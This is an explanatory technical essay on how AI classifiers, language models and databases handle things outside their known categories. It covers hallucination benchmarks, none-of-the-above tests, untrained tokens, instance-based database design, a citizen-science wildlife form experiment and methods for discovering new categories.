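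The hallucination rate is more informative when combined with the firm's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude answered correctly more often, but Gemini gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

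Scores have improved since the test launched, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The old and new scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones. These changes made the test harder, so a direct comparison probably understates the improvement in net scores.

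All these questions have answers, and most concern subjects that appear in some form in a model's training data. The test therefore measures how a model handles missing facts. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a person, product or species absent from that data.

### Finding out which names a model knows

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether 36 models recognised the names of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They gave the models each name with a short description of the entity's role or field, asked what they knew, and told them to answer "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, true fact that nobody could have guessed from the description.

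| Group | Average share of models that recognised a member |
|---|---|
| Invented people and tools | At most 2% |
| People listed as authors of GPT-5's system card | 9% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |

The name explained 56% of the variation in the verdicts, while the model explained only 9%. Models evidently tend to have the same gaps, so asking a second model is an unreliable way to find the gaps in the first. Invented papers reached 6%, probably because a descriptive title allows a good guess about the contents.

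Asking a model whether it knows a name is no substitute for such a test. Li and Shi conclude that a model's reports about its own knowledge reflect how well known a thing of that kind usually is, not what the model has learned. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

Li and Shi's score does not distinguish a refusal from an invented biography, because neither shows recognition. Someone checking a system in use should count them separately. A medical assistant that recognises 40% of drug names and declines to answer about the rest is much safer than one that recognises 60% and invents answers about the rest. The test should also include rare real names, slightly misspelled names and invented names. The invented names show how often the judge wrongly counts a guess as recognition.

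### Questions with no right option

A multiple-choice question makes a language model work somewhat like a closed-set classifier. If the options for "What is 7 + 5?" are 10, 11, 13 and 14, a model that would otherwise answer correctly must either break the format or choose a wrong number.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models multiple-choice questions with no correct option in arithmetic, specialist subjects and medicine. Models with alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and be helpful, often chose an invalid option. Base models, which lack that training, were better at rejecting all the options, and larger base models were better than smaller ones. Training a model to comply can therefore make it treat the options it is given as complete, so the mistake doesn't have to come from a lack of knowledge.

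In another type of test, Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025, *None of the Others*) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell for every model they tested. It fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and losses ranged from 10% to 93% across models. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

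A loss of this kind can have several causes. A model can often recognise a correct answer without being able to reject the alternatives. If it rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and these judgements are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. The model may also have memorised the original question and its answer, or have learned that "none of the above" is rarely correct. To find out whether a model ignores the extra option, a tester can first ask the same questions without any options and keep only those the model answers correctly.

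### Requests outside a service's list

Companies often use a model to sort customers' messages into intents, such as "check balance", "freeze card" and "transfer money". An out-of-scope request matches none of these intents. It may be unrelated to the service, like a question about the weather, or closely related, like "freeze my mortgage payments", which shares a word with "freeze card" but means something quite different.

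*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson et al., 2019) presents a dataset of requests for 150 intents and another 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Classifiers did well on the 150 intents but had trouble recognising the out-of-scope requests.

A large language model that replaces the classifier is still limited to the listed intents if the prompt restricts it to them. The model has probably learned what a mortgage is, but the program that receives its answer can only act on one of those intents. Adding "none of these" gives the model a correct choice, but the multiple-choice results suggest that it may not choose this option often enough, so the option is worth testing on requests that resemble listed intents. The model can also describe the request in its own words before matching it to the list. The description preserves what the customer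 wanted even when the match is wrong.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

A language model can also lack a usable representation of a single token. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and then train the model on another. A string that was common in the first collection but almost absent from the second gets its own token, but the model learns almost nothing about it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, some older GPT models produced unrelated words.

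Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically and found them in many models. A language model's last layer has a weight vector for each token, and the vectors of tokens that never occur in training end up close together, through the same effect that merges the weight vectors of empty classes in image classifiers. Land and Bartolo started from tokens that were certain to be unused, looked for others with similar weights, and checked these candidates by asking the model to repeat them.

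Tokens that were rare in training are easier to detect than unknown names, because the vocabulary is finite and developers can check every token before they release a model. An unfamiliar name usually consists of ordinary tokens that appeared many times in the training data, so this check would not flag it.

### Label lists in image-text models

Image-text models such as CLIP can classify images without training on a fixed set of classes. The user writes a list of labels, and the model turns the image and each label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. The user can change the classes by editing the list.

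But the model can still choose only from the labels on the list. Suppose the only labels are "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and a photograph of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.19 to the first and 0.17 to the second. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the logits are 19 and 17, and "cat" gets a probability of 88%. The model may have seen thousands of aeroplanes in training, but "aeroplane" isn't on the list. The keyboards described earlier, which CLIP labelled "computer", are another example.

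In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers and object detectors that choose labels from a list of words. The models often gave a listed label to objects that were not on the list. A threshold loose enough to catch most of the listed objects also let in many false matches, and a stricter one missed many listed objects.

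Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more classes to the list made the models worse, both at naming the objects of interest and at rejecting others. Each new label is another chance for a false match, and many labels are close in meaning. They also tried adding "negative" vectors to absorb objects that match none of the labels. These vectors serve the same purpose as the "none of these" class in an ordinary classifier, and it is likewise uncertain whether they resemble the unknown objects that actually appear.

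### Letting the model name the object

Newer models that accept images and write text don't need a list. A user can ask "What is the main object in the image?" and get a free-form answer. This helps the cat–dog system because a model that has learned to recognize foxes can write "fox" even if the system's builders never considered them.

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested 13 large multimodal models on ten collections of images, from everyday objects to very closely related classes. The models made two main kinds of error. Some answers were too general, such as "dog" for a picture of a pug. Others had the right level of detail but confused similar classes, such as two dog breeds. Better prompts and step-by-step reasoning reduced these errors.

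Overly general answers and wrong answers need different treatment when someone is looking for missing categories. "Dog" is a correct description of a pug, and a stricter prompt may produce the breed. Naming the wrong breed is false, but it looks as specific as a correct answer. Exact-match scoring would count both as failures, while scoring by similarity might give the wrong breed a high mark because breed names are closely related in meaning.

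Free naming is most useful for things that are missing from a system's list but familiar to the larger model. It can't supply a name that doesn't exist yet. A model shown one of the undescribed moths from Panama could correctly answer "moth", which would hide that the species is new, or it could name a similar species. Asking for more detail makes the second answer more likely. It is safer to ask for the broadest name the model is sure of, along with visible features, such as wing pattern and colour, that a specialist could use to identify the species later.

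## Designing records that can hold things without a class

A description of a moth's wings can help a specialist later only if the system can store it. If the database behind the camera accepts only names from a list of known species, a person or program entering the moth must leave it out or choose a name that is probably wrong. A better model would not help, because the database has no place for the right answer.

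Database designers have known about this problem since at least the 1970s. In *Data and Reality* (1978), William Kent argued that the categories in a database reflect its designers' choices, and that even a count depends on them. If an author has written two books and a library owns five copies of each, a bibliography needs two records and the library's catalogue needs ten, although both call what they count "books".

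In the same year, Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from a database counts as false. This works for an airline timetable, which lists every flight, but not for a wildlife survey. If a survey has no record of a certain mayfly in a stream, the mayfly may not live there, or perhaps nobody looked for it or the form had no entry for it. Closed-set classifiers similarly treat every class missing from their list as if it did not exist.

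### Inherent classification

Most databases have one table for each class of thing they store. Each table's columns are the properties that the designers expected members of the class to have, and the plan of tables and columns is called the schema. This design assumes that a thing can be recorded only as a member of a predefined class. In 2000, the information systems researchers Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand named this assumption "inherent classification."

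Imagine a city that surveys its traffic with two tables. "Bicycles" has columns for colour, gears and child seat, and "Motor vehicles" has columns for colour, number plate and fuel. An electric unicycle passes, and the surveyor decides that it is closer to a bicycle:

| Bicycle no. | Colour | Gears | Child seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Black | (empty) | No |

This row doesn't show that number 17 had one wheel and a motor. If the city later wants to count the electric unicycles on its roads, nobody can tell them from the bicycles in the records.

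Su (2003), in *A Database Management System to Support the Instance-based Data Model*, lists the problems that Parsons and Wand trace to inherent classification. The surveyor in the traffic example would soon run into most of those that arise in database design. An electric bicycle fits both tables, so the surveyor must either enter it twice or leave it out of one table, where people searching that table won't find it. Adding a table for electric unicycles means changing the schema and the programs that depend on it. Merging the survey with one from a neighbouring city, which files unicycles with mobility scooters, means reconciling two different sets of classes.

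Other problems appear in daily use. If the owner of bicycle 23 fits a motor to it, someone has to delete its record from one table and create a new one in another, which has no column for its gears. If the city abandons the class "Bicycles" and deletes the table, it loses the record of every bicycle.

People can also disagree about a class they all use. *On the Relevance of Classification Theory to Database Design* (Parsons, 1994) gives the example of a company's customers. The accounting department wants each customer's billing address, credit rating and purchases. The marketing department wants occupation, income and sales potential, and may count people who have never bought anything. Designers can create a general class with a subclass for each department, or one large class with many empty cells. Either way, they may have to rework the schema when the shipping department adds a third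 definition.

Parsons concludes that no set of classes is the single correct one for a domain. His formal model puts four conditions on a good set:

- At least one thing has all the properties that define a class.
- A class's definition includes every property that all its members share.
- No class merely combines the properties of other classes.
- Every property appears in the definition of at least one class.

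He proves that any domain with more than one property has more than one set of classes that meets these conditions. For example, suppose a cat and a dog both have fur, only the cat has retractable claws and only the dog barks. The classes "cat" and "dog" meet the conditions, and so do "cat", "dog" and "furry animal". The acceptable sets may not be equally useful, but the theorem undermines the idea that a designer who thinks hard enough will find a list that suits everybody.

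### Instances below, classes above

Parsons and Wand base their alternative on the principles that the world consists of things with properties and that classes are abstractions people create to describe useful similarities among those things. It follows that people should be able to record a thing before they classify it.

Their design therefore has two layers. The instance layer stores each thing and its properties. The class layer stores only definitions, each of which is a set of properties, and a thing belongs to every class whose properties it has. Here is the electric unicycle in the instance layer:

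| Thing | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Colour | Black |
| 17 | Wheels | 1 |
| 17 | Motor | Electric |
| 17 | Ridden by | Thing 52 |

The first three properties are intrinsic, meaning that they depend on the unicycle alone. "Ridden by" is a mutual property, which links it to something else, in this case its rider. The class layer might contain these definitions:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
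| Motorised vehicle | Has wheels and a motor |
| Electric unicycle (added a year later) | Has one wheel and an electric motor |

When the city adds the second definition, thing 17 becomes an electric unicycle without anyone editing its record, and it remains a motorised vehicle. Deleting either definition leaves the thing and its properties in place. Accounting and marketing departments could define "customer" differently and apply their definitions to the same people. *An Information Model Based on Classification Theory* also lets different users classify the same objects differently.

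The design has drawbacks. Old things can be matched to a new class only by properties that somebody recorded, so a class that requires a motor would miss a unicycle whose motor the surveyor forgot to mention. A program that follows the closed-world assumption would even infer that the unicycle had no motor. Su also notes that in Mario Bunge's philosophy, on which the design is based, lacking a property is not itself a property. A definition made up only of properties therefore can't directly express "vehicles without a motor", a class that a traffic survey may well need.

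Short definitions can also be too broad. A wheelbarrow with one wheel and an electric motor would count as an electric unicycle. Similarly, a classifier with high open space risk accepts inputs unlike any of its training examples.

Su built two working databases and a query language on these principles, which is good evidence that the design is practical to build. There is less evidence about how easily people can use it. In *Querying Instances*, Saghafi, Wand and Parsons (2016) gave 12 students printed data about a travel agency and a consulting firm. Half the students received the data as ordinary class tables, and half as a network of linked things. All of them explained aloud how they would answer four questions about each business. Students with the network averaged 3.50 out of 4 for the travel agency and 3.63 for the consulting firm, compared with 2.88 and 2.13 for those with the tables.

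Those averages come from six students per group, too few for a statistical test, and two of the three researchers had proposed the design themselves. An exercise on paper also can't show how the two kinds of database compare with millions of records.

### A wildlife survey with two forms

A larger test took place on NLNature, a website where members of the public reported wildlife in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The site collected 10,675 sightings between its opening in 2009 and its closure in 2022 (Wiersma, Clenche and colleagues, 2024, *Advantages and Drawbacks of Open-Ended, Use-Agnostic Citizen Science Data Collection*).

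In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), Lukyanenko, Parsons and colleagues report a six-month experiment on the site in 2013. They randomly assigned members to one of two forms that looked almost the same. One form (seen by 42 people) asked for a species from a list of 343. An ecologist had drawn up the list, and members and biologists had improved it over four years. The other form (seen by 39 people) let them describe a sighting with any classes or attributes they liked.

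| | Species list | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the form | 42 | 39 |
| Observations | 87 | 390 |
| Observations per person | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Observations that named a species | 87 | 211 |
| Reports of species missing from the list | 7 | 119 |

The differences in observations (p = 0.033) and in unanticipated species (p = 0.007) were both statistically significant. Free description even produced more species-level observations, although 46% of its entries were less specific than species.

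The server logs help explain the gap. One person typed "otter", which the form rejected because it required a species, and then entered "Little Brown Bat" under the same observation number. If this person had seen only an otter, the database recorded the wrong animal. Another typed "black bear scat", failed twice and settled for "Black Bear", so the database recorded droppings as an animal. Neither substitution is visible in the finished records. The researchers found them only because the site had kept what people typed before they chose a valid entry.

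The free descriptions also contained details that a species name can't convey. Some people noted that an animal was mating, wore a tag or had only one antler, and others described its surroundings, such as a nearby highway.

Several discoveries came from the group with the free form. One member photographed a mosquito with unusual bands on its legs, which turned out to be an Asian species that nobody had recorded in the province. Another sighting may be of a wingless wasp new to science, though confirming that would take a specimen. The finder's curiosity also contributed to the mosquito discovery. According to Wiersma and colleagues, he asked the site's administrators whether the mosquito could carry disease, and they passed his question to mosquito experts. He might have reported it whatever the form looked like.

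### How much depends on a few people

The averages in the field experiment are misleading because one person supplied 236 of the 390 free descriptions. The four most active people in that group supplied 315, or 81%. The figures that Lukyanenko and colleagues give for the most active members allow a rough correction:

| Observations per person | Species list | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.1 | 10.0 |
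| Without the most active person in each group | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Without the four most active people in each group | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The free form still leads, but its lead shrinks from nearly five times to about one and a half times. Reports of unanticipated species were just as unevenly spread across people. Their mean, standard deviation and skewness imply that one person supplied roughly 80 of the 119 reports. The rest of the free-form group would then have averaged about one each, still well above the 0.17 per person in the group with the list.

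A few enthusiasts dominate many projects of this kind, and one purpose of an open form is to let them report everything they find. But we can't tell from the experiment how much an open form would help the next project, because the total depends heavily on which group happens to include the enthusiast. Three people contributed 53% of the sightings over the life of NLNature, and two of them are co-authors of the 2024 article, so the site's most active members were not typical members of the public either.

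The form with the species list also had a box for "Unknown or uncertain species" and a comment field where people could name something else. All seven unanticipated species in that group came from the comments. Another six entries named no species, and the researchers left them out of the count because a strict species form would not have accepted them. Including them would raise the total only from 87 to 93, so the exclusion hardly affects the comparison. The small number also suggests that people seldom use an alternative to the list when it takes extra steps.

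### When "bird" counts as correct

In the field, nobody could check what people had seen, so Lukyanenko and colleagues showed pictures of known organisms to 108 business students, again assigned at random to the two forms. Each student saw six pictures for 40 seconds each. Some saw familiar organisms, such as a blue jay and a dandelion. Others saw moderately familiar ones, such as fireweed, or unfamiliar ones, such as a Lapland longspur.

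The researchers defined accuracy as the share of labels that were correct at any level, so "bird" was correct for an American robin. They defined completeness as the share of pictures for which a student entered anything, and precision as the share of labels that named a species, even the wrong one.

| Form and organisms | Accuracy | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species list, familiar | 83% | 97% | 100% |
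| Species list, moderately familiar | 12% | 69% | 100% |
| Species list, unfamiliar | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| Free description, familiar | 97% | 100% | 33% |
| Free description, moderately familiar | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Free description, unfamiliar | 96% | 100% | 4% |

With the species list, students did well only on organisms they already knew. They skipped more than half of the unfamiliar pictures and were nearly always wrong about the rest.

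The scoring, however, gave free description a large advantage. Each set contained three birds, an insect, a flower and a berry. A student who typed only "bird", "insect", "flower" and "berry" would have scored 100% for accuracy without identifying any species. Wiersma and colleagues explain that students with the free form could enter "gull" for a herring gull, while those with the list had to choose among many gulls. The high accuracy therefore shows that people can correctly name a broad category, which is much easier than identifying a species.

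The precision figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Students with the free form could give several labels for one picture, and they produced about four times as many labels in total. If a student entered "bird", "robin" and "American Robin", only one label in three would name a species, even though the student had fully identified the bird.

The laboratory test also did not include the most useful alternative, a list with classes at several levels. If students could have chosen "gull" or "bird" from a menu, much of the difference in accuracy might have disappeared. The experiment is strong evidence against requiring people to name a species they don't know, but much weaker evidence that a form should have no predefined classes.

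Unlike coarse classes, free attributes can also preserve evidence that a later reader needs in order to classify something more specifically. Two researchers checked 824 attributes that the students had entered and found that between 95% and 98% were correct at each level of familiarity.

### Recovering the species afterwards

Lukyanenko and colleagues tested whether someone else could identify species from such descriptions. They took descriptions of 16 organisms from an earlier study and revealed the attributes one at a time to local natural history experts. The experts identified 41% of the organisms from the descriptions alone and 59% from photographs. When an expert could recognise an organism in a photograph, the description was enough about 60% of the time. When they could not settle on one species, they could usually narrow the choice to fewer than five.

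The researchers then trained standard machine-learning methods on the same kind of data. The descriptions came from 125 non-experts, and the researchers encoded each description as a row of ones and zeros that recorded which attributes the person had used. Average accuracy was above 70%, and the best method, which combines many decision trees, reached an average F-measure of 0.76. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time if the 16 species were equally common.

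This recovers much of the lost precision, but only for species the model already covers. The decision trees formed a closed-set classifier, so a description of a seventeenth species would have received one of the same 16 names. A project that processed its open descriptions this way and kept only the output would bring back the problem the form had avoided. To prevent this, the project needs to keep the original descriptions and add a rejection rule for those that match no species well.

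Open descriptions also take work to organise. In the field experiment, the 179 observations that named no species came with 222 different class names and 43 different attributes. When Lukyanenko and colleagues presented their results to geographers, some worried about the time they would spend cleaning such data. For a narrow project with trained observers and a fixed purpose, such as a count of puffins on one stretch of coast, the researchers recommend predefined classes.

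### Things that exist because people say so

An otter exists whether or not anyone classifies it, but some things exist only because of rules and agreements. Eriksson and Ågerfalk's *Information Modelling Based on a Meaningful Use of Language* gives the example of a car dealer who offers a customer a Volvo for €21,000. The dealer could instead state that the car's price is €21,000, but only the offer commits the dealer to sell. Nobody could discover the offer by inspecting the car. The offer has its own number, expiry date and consequences for both people, so the dealer's database should record it separately from the car.

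Eriksson and Ågerfalk object that work based on Bunge's philosophy leaves out this socially constructed part of the world. In *Institutional ontology for Conceptual Modeling*, Eriksson, Johannesson and Bergholtz (2018) give guidelines for modelling it, illustrated with a case from the welfare sector. In 2019 the same three researchers used the argument to criticise instance-based modelling directly.

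They accept that designers should pay more attention to individual things and that current modelling languages need rebuilding. But they think the case against classes wrongly assumes that instances are mainly material objects and that a class must come with a long, stable list of attributes. In their view, an instance is anything people can refer to and identify uniquely when they communicate. A class may only establish how to identify its members, and people need at least that much to record a thing at all.

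Kent's example of books shows why identity matters. A librarian can't say whether two entries describe the same book without deciding whether "book" means a work or a copy. *Speaking things into existence* makes a related distinction between grouping similar objects and telling apart individuals within a group. Parsons and Wand's second layer deals with the grouping, but telling individuals apart has to happen in the first layer, before any class definition applies.

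Supporters of instance-based records repeated their criticism of predefined classes in *Universal conceptual modeling* (Lukyanenko, Samuel and colleagues, 2024). They argue that languages that require or encourage objects to belong to such classes make varied and changing data hard to represent. That is a good reason for flexibility, but it does not answer the objection about identity.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because whether a record needs a class at the start depends on what it describes. The two-layer design can store an offer as a thing with mutual properties that link it to the dealer, the customer and the car. But whoever creates the record must already know that the thing is an offer, because otherwise there is nothing to assign an identifier to. Requiring a class at the start therefore makes sense for offers, permits and enrolments. For an animal in a photograph,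 a system can assign an identifier and leave the class open, as long as its designers have decided whether the identifier refers to the photograph, the animal or one sighting of the animal.

### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

A fixed schema and a fixed list of labels fail in similar ways. Both present a set of classes as if it were complete, so they can turn an unfamiliar thing into a plausible record of a familiar one. The person who replaced "otter" with "Little Brown Bat" manually made the kind of substitution that a closed-set classifier makes automatically.

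A person filling in a restrictive form can still refuse to answer. In the laboratory, students left 60% of the unfamiliar organisms blank when they could answer only by picking a species. A closed-set classifier without a rejection rule would have labelled every one, so its mistakes are harder to notice than those in a class-based database, where empty cells and abandoned entries give some warning.

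More importantly, a person can record that a vehicle had one wheel and an electric motor even if no class in the database uses those properties, whereas a neural network's feature vector may omit such details because it holds only what training rewarded. In the toy cat–dog model, the vector left out the aeroplane's engines and windows.

Saving feature vectors is therefore only a partial substitute for an instance layer. A team can define "fox" later and find the old foxes without running the encoder again, but only if a classifier can separate foxes from dogs in the saved vectors.

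The input itself is the closest equivalent to a thing's raw properties, but it contains only what the sensor captured. Two species of moth that differ mainly in their DNA may look the same in a photograph, and a written description leaves out any property the observer didn't notice.

### What to store

An AI system can borrow the main advantage of the two-layer design without replacing its whole database. It needs to give each input a permanent identifier before it assigns a label, and to store labels as later judgements about that input. For a fox that reached the cat–dog app, the records might look like this:

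| Type of record | Contents for input 5201 |
|---|---|
| Input | Photograph, time, camera |
| Model output | Encoder version, feature vector, both logits, label "dog" with probability 0.97 |
| Description | "Reddish coat, bushy tail with a white tip" |
| Label on 3 May | "Dog", from the model |
| Label on 9 May | "Wild member of the dog family", from a reviewer |
| Label on 2 June | "Fox", from a specialist |

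Feature vectors take up little space. A vector of 384 numbers at four bytes each takes about 1.5 kilobytes, so a system that receives 10,000 images a day would need 5.6 gigabytes a year to store their vectors. Storing the photographs themselves, at two megabytes each, would need 7.3 terabytes. A team that can't keep every photograph could keep all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because a detector that accepts foxes as dogs won't flag the fox photographs. If photographs show people, privacy rules may limit how long the team can store them.

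The encoder version matters because retraining changes the features. Vectors from two versions are generally not comparable, even if both have 384 numbers. To search old and new inputs together, the team would have to run the new encoder on the stored photographs, which is another reason to keep at least some of them.

The database should also record why an input has no ordinary label. An empty cell could mean that nobody has reviewed the input, that a reviewer could not tell what it was, or that a reviewer was sure it fitted none of the classes. Only the last is direct evidence of a missing category. If the database stores all three as an empty cell, a program may treat unreviewed inputs as if they contained nothing new, which repeats the error of the closed-world assumption.

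Reviewers don't have to guess if they can choose a coarser label. Someone who can't identify a fox may still know that it is a mammal, and the system can store "mammal" as a true label that others can refine. But reviewers who can always answer "animal" may stop trying to be specific, and the low precision of free description on NLNature shows how much detail could be lost. A form can instead ask for the most specific name the reviewer is sure of.

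Leaving an input unclassified should be as easy as choosing a label. NLNature's species form hid alternatives behind a tick box and a comment field, and few people used them. The team's reports should count unclassified inputs too, because the option loses its benefit if reports show only the named classes. The system should also log entries that the form rejects, since a failed attempt to type "otter" is a direct sign that the list lacks something a user needs.

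When a label changes, the system should add the new label with its date and source and keep the old one. If foxes were first labelled "dog" and later "fox", the record then shows which known class they were mistaken for and how long the mistake lasted. The system must also keep the input's other data. In a database with one table per class, moving a record from "dogs" to "foxes" can drop whatever the new table has no column for. Losing data when a label changes can be dangerous in a system that acts in real time. Before a fatal crash in 2018, a self-driving test car stopped using a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabelled her.

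## Turning rejected inputs into new categories

A database full of rejected inputs is the raw material for new categories, but somebody still has to work out what the inputs are and teach the model to recognise them. Bendale and Boult gave this task its formal definition in 2015 and named it open-world recognition. Their definition describes a loop:

1. **Recognise.** The system scores the input for each known class and finds the highest score.
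2. **Detect novelty.** If no score is high enough, the system gives the input the temporary label "unknown".
3. **Label.** People examine the unknown inputs and name them. If they find m new classes, the list of known classes grows by m.
4. **Learn.** The system adds a scoring function for each new class without retraining everything, and the loop starts again.

Each new scoring function must also limit open space risk. Otherwise, a model that had learned to reject foxes might start assigning many kinds of unfamiliar inputs to the class it had just added.

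### Nearest Non-Outlier

Bendale and Boult's own method, Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by the average of its feature vectors. The score of input x for class i is

f_i(x) = c (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖ / τ), with c = Γ(m/2 + 1) / (π^(m/2) τ^m)

Here μ_i is the class average, and W is a matrix that converts the features into m new ones that make the classes easier to separate. The threshold τ is the greatest distance from an average at which the system still accepts an input. The constant c is 1 divided by the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius τ. It is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is chosen or whether the input is rejected. If every score is zero or negative, the system treats the input as unknown.

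Suppose a cat–dog model has two features, W leaves them unchanged, and τ is 4. The average cat is at (6, 0) and the average dog at (0, 6). A rabbit at (6, 5) is 5 units from the average cat and about 6.1 from the average dog. Without c, its scores are 1 − 5/4 = −0.25 for cat and about −0.52 for dog, so the system rejects it. It also rejects rabbits at (5, 6) and (7, 7). After a reviewer labels all three, the system averages them to get (6, 6), and "rabbit" becomes a known class.

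| Input after the addition | Cat score | Dog score | Rabbit score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rabbit, (5, 5) | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.65 | Rabbit |
| Unusual cat, (6, 3.5) | 0.13 | −0.63 | 0.38 | Rabbit, wrongly |

A new class can take over space that an old one used to occupy. The model may now put an unusual cat in the new class when it would have labeled it "cat" before, even though the cat class itself hasn't changed. The old classes therefore need testing again after every addition.

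Bendale and Boult learned W from 200 ImageNet classes, which took 22 hours, and then added 300 more classes only by computing their averages. In a test on those 500 classes and 500 unknown ones, accuracy was almost 74% higher, in relative terms, than with a nearest-average classifier that couldn't reject inputs. The size of the gain isn't surprising, because such a classifier gets every unknown image wrong. In a smaller but more informative test, adding a softmax threshold to the same classifier hardly helped, which suggests that measuring distance directly matters.

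The method is fast because it keeps W fixed. But W may have discarded distinctions that weren't needed for the first 200 classes, and a new average can't recover them. A single average can also be a poor summary of a class. In a map of handwritten digits by Geng and colleagues, the digits 1 and 5 each formed several separate clusters, and a point halfway between two clusters may not resemble any real digit.

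### Grouping inputs before anyone names them

Nearest Non-Outlier leaves all the labelling to people. If a program first groups similar inputs, a reviewer can name a whole group at once. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) surveys two versions of this task. Novel category discovery assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class, while generalised category discovery allows unlabelled inputs from both known and new classes.

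The second version is the realistic one for rejected inputs, because most of them can belong to known classes. In the earlier example of a system with 10,000 inputs a day, only 40 of the 535 flagged inputs came from unknown classes. Generalised discovery can also search the inputs the detector accepted, which include the foxes labelled "dog".

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, formalised the task and proposed a method with four steps:

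1. **Train the features.** Start from an image encoder pretrained without labels. Train it to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image, using all the images, and to different images of the same known class, using only the labelled ones.
2. **Cluster everything together.** Use k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest cluster average, recomputes the averages, and repeats. Labelled images must stay in the cluster of their own class, while unlabelled images may join any cluster.
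3. **Estimate the number of clusters.** Cluster all the images with different values of k and measure how well the clusters reproduce the known classes. Keep the k that does best. (In practice this comes before the final clustering.)
4. **Match clusters to classes.** To measure accuracy, pair clusters with true classes one to one in the way that makes the most images correct. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

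Step 3 assumes that the new classes are about as fine-grained as the known ones. The estimated number of classes was exactly right for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but it was 231 for a collection of 200 bird species and only 520 for one of 683 plant species. Step 4 requires the true labels of the unlabelled images, so it can only be done in a test. In real use, somebody has to look at the clusters.

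Vaze and colleagues chose clustering because networks with a trained labelling layer tended to favour the known classes. On CIFAR-100, one such network identified 78% of images from known classes and 19% of images from new ones. Their clustering method identified 76% and 67%, respectively.

### Current accuracy, and a flaw in how researchers measure it

Most recent methods have gone back to a trained labelling layer, with better safeguards. Training on labelled examples fixes the meanings of the layer's outputs for known classes, so only the outputs for new classes have no preset meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, noticed that the standard test nevertheless uses the Hungarian algorithm to reassign every output, including those for known classes.

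In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, a model gives 46 images of a new class the label of a known class and puts 44 images of that known class in a new cluster. It places only 12 images of the two classes correctly. The standard test swaps the two outputs and counts the 90 misplaced images as correct. Wang and colleagues instead keep the known labels fixed and match only new clusters to new classes.

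They scored seven combinations of method and encoder both ways. The table gives accuracy on new classes, with the best of the seven in each column:

| Collection | 2022 method, standard test | Best in 2026, standard test | Best in 2026, known labels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 66.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 48.7% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 29.9% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
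| Plants (Herbarium 19) | 27.0% | 41.1% | 18.5% |

Discovery now works well for everyday objects. On the plants, which are closest to a real search for new species, the apparent progress mostly disappears. One method fell from 38.3% to 12.6%, and the method that ranked first under the standard test ranked fourth under the other. Comparing published results on closely related classes therefore requires knowing which matching was used for each.

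Even the corrected figures are optimistic, for two reasons. The methods are given the number of classes to find. The best results on birds and cars also come from encoders based on CLIP, whose training data may have included many of the "new" classes, along with their names.

Some methods use text to separate classes that look alike. *Learning Like Humans* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) generates a textual concept for each unlabelled image by analogy with the labelled ones and combines it with the image's visual features.

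### Language models that name the clusters

K-means labels each cluster only with a number, so the clusters still need names. In *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing the steps that AI agents take, a language model names each cluster after reading a small sample from it. This takes little compute, but the sample from a mixed cluster may contain only items from its largest group, and the name will then be wrong for the rest.

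Newer systems let the language model change the clusters as well as name them. *NILC* (2025), which looks for new intents in customers' messages, keeps a written summary of each cluster alongside its average vector. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, go further and divide the work among several language-model agents:

- Six or more proposers each read a random sample and draft a list of categories.
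- A synthesizer merges the drafts, checking a few texts before it treats two categories as the same.
- An auditor tries to place texts that no agent has seen, rates each fit from 1 to 5, and may answer "none".
- An investigator searches for evidence on a particular doubt, such as whether to merge two categories.
- A critic looks for overlaps, gaps and categories that are much broader than the others.

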